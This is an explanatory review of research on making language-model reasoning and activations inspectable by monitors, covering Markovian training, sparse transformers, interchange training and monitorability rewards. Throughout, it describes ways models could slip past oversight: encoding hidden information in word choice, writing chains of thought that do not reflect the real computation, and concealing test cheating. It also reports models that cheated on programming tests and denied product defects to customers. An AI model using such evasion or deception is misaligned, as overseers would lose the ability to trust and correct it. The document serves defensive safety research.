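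The Alignment Research Center had considered a method very similar to natural language autoencoders. Some proposals rewarded a reporter for helping another AI, and the most common version trained that second AI to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. The center objected that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Natural language autoencoders have the same weakness, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

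Training may not lead the models to exploit this loophole very much. Both start as copies of the model whose activations they describe, so they begin with the ordinary meanings of words, and keeping those meanings may be easier than inventing a code. The evidence so far suggests that this inductive bias often helps, but it could weaken with longer training or fail on unusual activations, where an accurate translation matters most.

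Interventions offer a more direct check. Suppose the description includes the model's suspicion that it is being tested. An experimenter could change only that part, have the reconstructor turn the edited description back into an activation, and put that activation into the model. If the model then behaved as though it were in real use, this would be evidence that the description was accurate and that the model used what it described. If the model's behavior didn't change, the description might be wrong, or the model might represent the suspicion without acting on it.

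Translated activations are not always more informative than ordinary text. *eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with nlas* translated a monitor's activations to see whether it had noticed cheating that it failed to report. On some datasets, the translations revealed more than the monitor's direct verdicts. But reading the monitor's chain of thought was more useful than either.

A second source of evidence can help even if it is less accurate than the first, if it fails in different cases. Suppose a text monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and an activation monitor misses 40%. If their failures are independent, only 8% of harmful actions get past both. If the activation monitor misses everything the text monitor misses, the figure stays at 20%. This could happen if both monitors were trained on labels from people who had mistaken those actions for harmless ones.

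## Whether training can be steered toward inspectable computation

Wang and colleagues' experiments with arithmetic models suggest that written steps make a model more likely to learn the stepwise route if the steps contain no errors and are simpler than the prompt. But developers cannot always supply such steps, and a large model may be able to solve the problem directly. Other researchers have changed which information the network can access, how its parts connect, or what the objective rewards. Some then edited the text or the activations to check whether the model used them. Others measured only whether a monitor could predict more from the text, which is weaker evidence about the mechanism.

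### Removing the question before the answer

The most direct way to stop a model from skipping its written reasoning is to hide the question when it answers. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, call this Markovian training. The model reads a question and writes a CoT of limited length, for example 100 tokens for grade-school mathematics. It then has to predict the answer $a$ from its CoT $z$ alone, and its reward is

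$$R=\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid z)-\ln\pi'(a\mid z')$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi'$ is a frozen copy of the original, which answers from its own CoT $z'$. The reward is higher when the trained model's CoT makes the correct answer more likely than $z'$ did. A separate penalty keeps the trained model's writing close to the original's.

Viteri and colleagues also trained a second version in the same way, except that it could still see the question when it answered. These are the accuracies for open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

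| Task | Before training | Answers from CoT alone | Answers from question and CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The first column makes the gains look larger than they are. MMLU questions have four options, so the original model's 21.4% is below chance, and it probably often failed to give a usable answer. The last two columns better show the effect of the restriction, which lowered scores by 3.6 points on average but by 13 points on MMLU. Training took only about 10 hours per run.

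To test causal use, the researchers deleted or replaced parts of the CoT. On average, the restricted version lost 8.9 points more accuracy than the unrestricted one. The design nearly guarantees this gap, because the unrestricted version can go back to the question when its CoT is damaged. Replacing digits comes closest to editing the content of a step, and it produced a gap of only half a point. The tests also measured only whether answers got worse, not whether changing a number led to the answer it implied.

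The addition task is more informative. Replacing a fifth of the characters in the CoT made about half of the correct answers wrong in both versions. The unrestricted model therefore relied heavily on its CoT even though it could see all fifteen numbers, as we would expect if it could not add them without writing.

### Why forced use does not fix the meaning

Under Markovian training, the answer depends only on the written step, so the model can no longer ignore the step and work from the prompt. But this constrains only how the model gets from the step to the answer, not how it produces the step.

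Suppose the question is 2×9−19 modulo 97. The model could work out 96 internally, write plausible working that ends in 96, and copy that last number as its answer. Editing the final 96 would then change the answer, but editing the 18 earlier in the working would not. The model could also repeat the question in its CoT and solve it from there, ignoring the working in between. Or it could hide information in its choice of words, much as concept scores can carry more information than their names suggest.

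Viteri and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility, since their method makes the CoT sufficient for the answer without ensuring that it mirrors the internal computation. They also report that CoTs from the trained model helped other models predict the answers, including GPT-2, which is probably too weak to decode a sophisticated private code. This is good evidence that the CoT carries its information in ordinary language. It is only weak evidence about whether the model worked out the answer before writing the CoT, because any model can read an answer stated plainly in the text.

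The main argument on that point is that the model cannot solve a hard problem in the time it takes to read it. This is plausible for an 8-billion-parameter model adding fifteen numbers. The model's CoTs also changed during training from a list of numbers with a wrong total to a series of running sums. Like the necessity argument, this argument gets weaker as models become more capable without CoT, so Markovian training would offer the least assurance for the strongest models.

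### Training with most weights at zero

Another structural change makes the network itself easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small OpenAI models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

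The researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary dense one that had about the same pretraining loss. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit in each network that could still do the task. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, so the sparsity constraint had selected a more readable mechanism with little or no increase in loss.

One circuit, with 12 components and 9 connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks and another represents which kind they are. An attention head then copies this information to the place where the string ends. The circuits generally still performed their tasks when the researchers froze the rest of the network at its average activations, and performance fell sharply when they removed the circuits.

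They also used a circuit to predict a failure. To track how deeply a Python list is nested, one model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This supports their account of the mechanism better than circuit size does, because a wrong account would have been unlikely to predict such a specific error.

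A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier ones. A researcher also needed about a day to interpret each of three circuits.

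Another option, which takes less compute, is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. They tried this on only two tasks.

None of these models wrote out reasoning, so the results do not show whether sparsity would favour a stepwise route over a skip-step one. Sparsity would mainly make it easier to find out which route a network had learned.

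### Rewarding the right response to a swapped value

Developers can also write the intended mechanism into the objective. In interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, the researcher first writes a small program $\mathcal{C}$ that solves the task through an intermediate variable $V$. The researcher then chooses a set of neurons, $\Pi(V)$, that should hold this variable. During training, the network runs on one input, $b$, with those neurons set to the values they would have had on another input, $s$. It has to produce the output that the program gives after the same swap:

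$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(\mathcal{C},b,s,V),\ \text{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}^\theta,b,s,\Pi(V))\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{N}^\theta$ is the network and IntInv is the output after the swap.

In the modulo-97 task, a researcher could take the internal value for 2×15, which is 30, substitute it for the value of 2×9 in a run on 2×9−19, and train the network to answer 11. A network that bypassed this value would still answer 96, so its loss would be higher than that of a network that used it.

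Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that should say "true" only when both of its inputs are true. One hidden unit is supposed to hold the first input and the other the second. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, the units compute

$$h_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2\qquad\qquad h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2$$

and the network says "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is more than 1. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. Now take $h_1$ from the input (true, false), which is 0.45, and $h_2$ from (false, true), which is 0.5. Both units are supposed to mean "true", but their sum is 0.95 and the network says "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way. After one update of interchange training, all 32 succeed and the network's ordinary answers are the same as before.

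Geiger and colleagues found the same separation between answers and mechanism in a larger experiment, where they fine-tuned BERT to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate. When they used their program only to generate extra training examples, BERT's answers were almost perfect, but it responded to very few of the swaps as the program would. With interchange training, it did almost perfectly on both. This is some of the clearest evidence that the training objective can determine which mechanism a model learns, even when the usual accuracy score cannot distinguish between the mechanisms.

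Better generalisation is a benefit less specific to interchange training. In a task with handwritten digits, the method raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations from 0% to 94%, but extra training examples alone raised it to 91%.

The main drawback of interchange training is that someone has to know the right algorithm in advance, and nobody can write one for most of what a language model does. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) identifies prior knowledge of the algorithm as the assumption that separates interchange training from its own approach, in which the network has to discover its functional organisation. Later uses of interchange training have been fairly specialised, such as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) and *CAuSE* (2025), which explains classifiers that combine several types of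 data.

Training can also fail to instil the mechanism even when the program is known. In a task of following commands in a grid, Geiger and colleagues' best version responded correctly to only 12% of swaps when tested on new directions, and to 8% when tested on longer sequences of actions than in training.

### Rewarding text that predicts the output

A more general objective needs no program. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to increase the conditional mutual information $I(O;Z\mid X)$, which is how much the CoT $Z$ reveals about the output $O$ beyond what the prompt $X$ already reveals. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ CoTs, each followed by an output. The reward for CoT $z_i$ and output $o_i$ is

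$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right)\right]$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose the model gives a one-token output a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, and the reward is $\log(0.8/0.275)$, or about 1.07. If the probability were 0.8 after all four CoTs, the reward would be zero.

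Giving the model a different CoT is an intervention, so a high reward means that the output depends on the text, though not necessarily on what the text says. A model could earn the reward by starting its CoT with "First" before one kind of output and "Firstly" before another. To discourage such codes, Anwar and colleagues limit how far training may change the outputs that follow a given CoT. They also direct the reward at the less informative CoTs, so that the model cannot raise its score just by improving those that are already clear.

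The objective cannot distinguish stepwise from skip-step models when the prompt determines the answer. A model that always writes 18−19 and then 96 gets a reward of zero either way, because all its CoTs for that prompt are the same. The method can therefore help most when a model might act in several ways, which includes many of the cases that concern overseers.

Anwar and colleagues first applied it to three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative:

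- They had trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter CoTs, which lowered a language model's rating of its reasoning on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the saving in length. Rewarding longer text did about as well here.
- A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to cheat on programming tests and conceal it. Cheating fell from 86% of programs to 27%, and the share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37%. Rewarding length alone raised that share only to 3.9%.
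- Another version of GPT-OSS-120B had learned to deny product defects to customers. Denials fell from 56% to 25% of the relevant cases, and the monitor caught 93% of the remaining ones, up from 40%.

In the programming test, the share of all programs that cheated without the monitor catching it fell from about 85% to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less rather than because the monitor caught more. The researchers had one version of the model write code from the other version's CoTs, and found that the new CoTs accounted for most of the increase in correct programs. The old version could already turn those CoTs into correct code but had rarely written such CoTs itself.

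They also measured the chain of thought's causal influence on the outcome by cutting it short and checking how the outcome probabilities changed. This influence rose for the programming and customer-support models. Before training, the programming model often described a general solution while writing a program that simply returned the expected test results. After training, its description more often matched its program.

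The evidence about causal use is weaker for ordinary models. On a benchmark of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases) at predicting from partial reasoning whether a response would be unsafe rose from 64% to 75%. But the measured causal influence of the chain of thought did not increase. The monitor apparently improved because the model less often wrote that it would comply with a harmful request and then didn't comply.

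In a test of ethical judgments with a hint towards one answer, the share of CoTs containing at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%, though the 95% intervals overlap considerably. The CoTs also became about twice as long, so the passages that mattered made up a smaller part of the text, which is a drawback for an overseer with limited time.

### Rewarding disclosure

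A narrower approach is to train a model to mention specific influences on its answer. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, built pairs of prompts that differ only in an added influence, such as a suggested answer, new evidence, or pressure to deceive or underperform. They compared three ways to train on them:

- A copy of the model receives private guidance to explain the role of the influence and writes example responses. The model then learns to imitate these without seeing the guidance.
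- Reinforcement learning gives 4 points if the influence has its intended effect and the CoT says so, and takes away 2 points if only one of these is true. If neither is true, the score is zero.
- The model writes its own responses, and a copy with the private guidance scores every token of the CoT. The model moves its probabilities towards those of the copy.

The experiments used three models and three monitors, in 27 combinations. A score closely related to g-mean² rose in all of them. Reinforcement learning raised it from 46 to 76 out of 100 for Mistral Small under one monitor, but the smallest gain was 0.01.

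Fu and colleagues also address the generous scoring of intervention tests. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be how often the target answer occurs with and without the influence, and let TPR be the share of target answers under the influence that the monitor flags. The share it flags of those the influence really caused, $r_c$, then satisfies

$$\max\left\{0,\frac{\text{TPR}+R-1}{R}\right\}\le r_c\le\min\left\{1,\frac{\text{TPR}}{R}\right\},\qquad R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

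Guan and colleagues use the upper limit. In their illustration, flagging 71% of the hinted answers earned the maximum score, but by the lower limit the monitor might have caught only 58% of the answers the hint caused. Scores based on the lower limit rose in 26 of the 27 combinations, so the improvement does not seem to come only from using the upper limit.

However, the reinforcement learning reward in the deception tasks gives 4 points to a model that deceives and admits it in its chain of thought, and none to an honest model. Training could therefore make a model more deceptive as well as more transparent. A developer would need to add a reward for honesty or keep such tasks out of this kind of training.

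None of these experiments edited the CoT to see whether the answer depended on it. A model could learn to mention the hint because doing so is rewarded, without changing how it reaches its answers. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that higher scores do not establish better faithfulness, and they did not test models that were trying to conceal something.

### What ordinary reinforcement learning does

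Most reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards correct answers and leaves the CoT alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* follows two small models through 800 steps of such training on different kinds of data. The table gives changes in g-mean², averaged over both models:

| Training data | Gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
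| All types combined | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability improved early and then mostly stalled, and the data made a large difference. The contrast between early and later gains is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the early figure uses the best result from the first 300 steps, which partly reflects luck, and the later figure counts only improvement beyond that result.

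Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. After a run on the other data types, 600 more steps on instruction-following data raised the smaller model's peak score from 0.42 to 0.57. Very hard problems helped little. A model trained on hard mathematics problems scored 0.21 on average, compared with 0.39 for one trained on easy ones, perhaps because the first model seldom found a correct answer to learn from.

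Better scores did not clearly mean that the models used their reasoning more. In versions with higher scores, the answer tended to attend less to the reasoning and more to the prompt. Attention is weak evidence of causal use, so a second test swapped the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer followed. For the larger model, this measure mostly rose and fell with g-mean². For the smaller one, the relationship varied between tasks. The paper attributes the gains to narrower, more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt.

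*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested more directly whether later training changes how a model uses its reasoning. The researchers gave two versions of a model, from different stages of training, both their own and each other's reasoning on 100 addition problems. The supplied reasoning clearly affected the answers, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that later training changed how the model responded to it. With only 100 problems, they could have missed a modest change.

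According to Anwar and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training a model directly against a CoT monitor can make its bad behaviour less visible without removing it. This is compatible with the early gains in monitorability, because a reward for correct answers gives a model no direct reason to hide anything. When training penalises what a monitor finds, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by producing a less revealing CoT.

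The newer objectives also shape the text, but they push the model to say more. Anwar and colleagues don't use a monitor's output in training, so their method does not teach the model what a particular monitor detects. Fu and colleagues do use a monitor's output, but they reward the model when the monitor detects what it is meant to detect. We don't yet know whether the effects of either approach would last through later training that made concealment useful.

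### When the measure becomes the target

A measure of inspectability may stop tracking the mechanism once developers train on it. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* because they rewarded models when the CoT agreed with a probe's reading of their activations. A model could satisfy that reward by changing its computation, changing its description of that computation, or producing activations that mislead the probe.

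One of their tasks was two-digit multiplication. To multiply 47 by 36, a model writes 282 and 1,410 and adds them to get 1,692. The probe predicts whether the total comes from the two written numbers or from memory. After training, the researchers replaced the written numbers with wrong ones. On problems where training had brought the probe's reading and the CoT closer together, the share of outputs that changed rose from 29% to 72%, so the models had begun to use the numbers they wrote.

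The two other tasks were questions with a misleading hint and questions that link two facts. On both, the agreement between probe and CoT also improved, but the effect of interventions barely changed (from 60% to 63%, and from 61% to 65%). The models had learned to describe more accurately what they were already doing. That is useful to an overseer, but later training may easily undo it, as with any rationalization.

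The jump to 72% overstates the general effect. The models improved on only a minority of the problems, and the change over the whole test set was smaller. Hong and colleagues also counted any change in the output, even if it did not follow from the edited numbers. Even so, their interventions revealed a difference between the tasks that the agreement score alone would not have shown.

This suggests a test that a developer should hold back from training. Suppose a new objective raises a monitor's score from 0.5 to 0.8. The developer could take 1,000 calculations that the model can do without writing out steps, change an intermediate value everywhere it appears in the model's written working, and count how often the answer changes to the one the new value implies. If that share stays at 10%, training has probably changed only what the model reports. If it rises from 10% to 70%, the model has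 begun to use its written steps. The test should use problems the model can already solve directly, because it may already have needed the text for harder ones.

The edits should differ from any used in training. Given Macar and colleagues' results with handwritten edits, they should also come from the model's own alternative reasoning where possible. The tests should include unfamiliar tasks as well. Hong and colleagues found that training on hints improved agreement on the two-fact questions, and training on those questions improved agreement on hints, but neither helped with multiplication. A developer who tested only on tasks similar to those used in training would have overestimated how far the improvement extended.

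Measuring the gain with a second tool can show whether it depends on the first. Hong and colleagues' results also improved when measured with tools they had not used in training, such as an analysis of attention patterns for multiplication. Three language models used as judges all rated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning as improved after Anwar and colleagues' training. These checks make it less likely that the models exploited a quirk of one probe or judge, but different judges can share the same mistakes, and none of the checks tests whether what they measure causally affects the model's output.

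Developers should also repeat the tests after further capability training, and with the model instructed to conceal its reasoning. A model whose reasoning is readable by default may still be able to hide it when given an incentive. Developers should not use the results to choose between versions of the model. If a company trains twenty versions and releases the one that does best on the editing test, it needs a new test to find out how the released model works, because the first was part of the selection.
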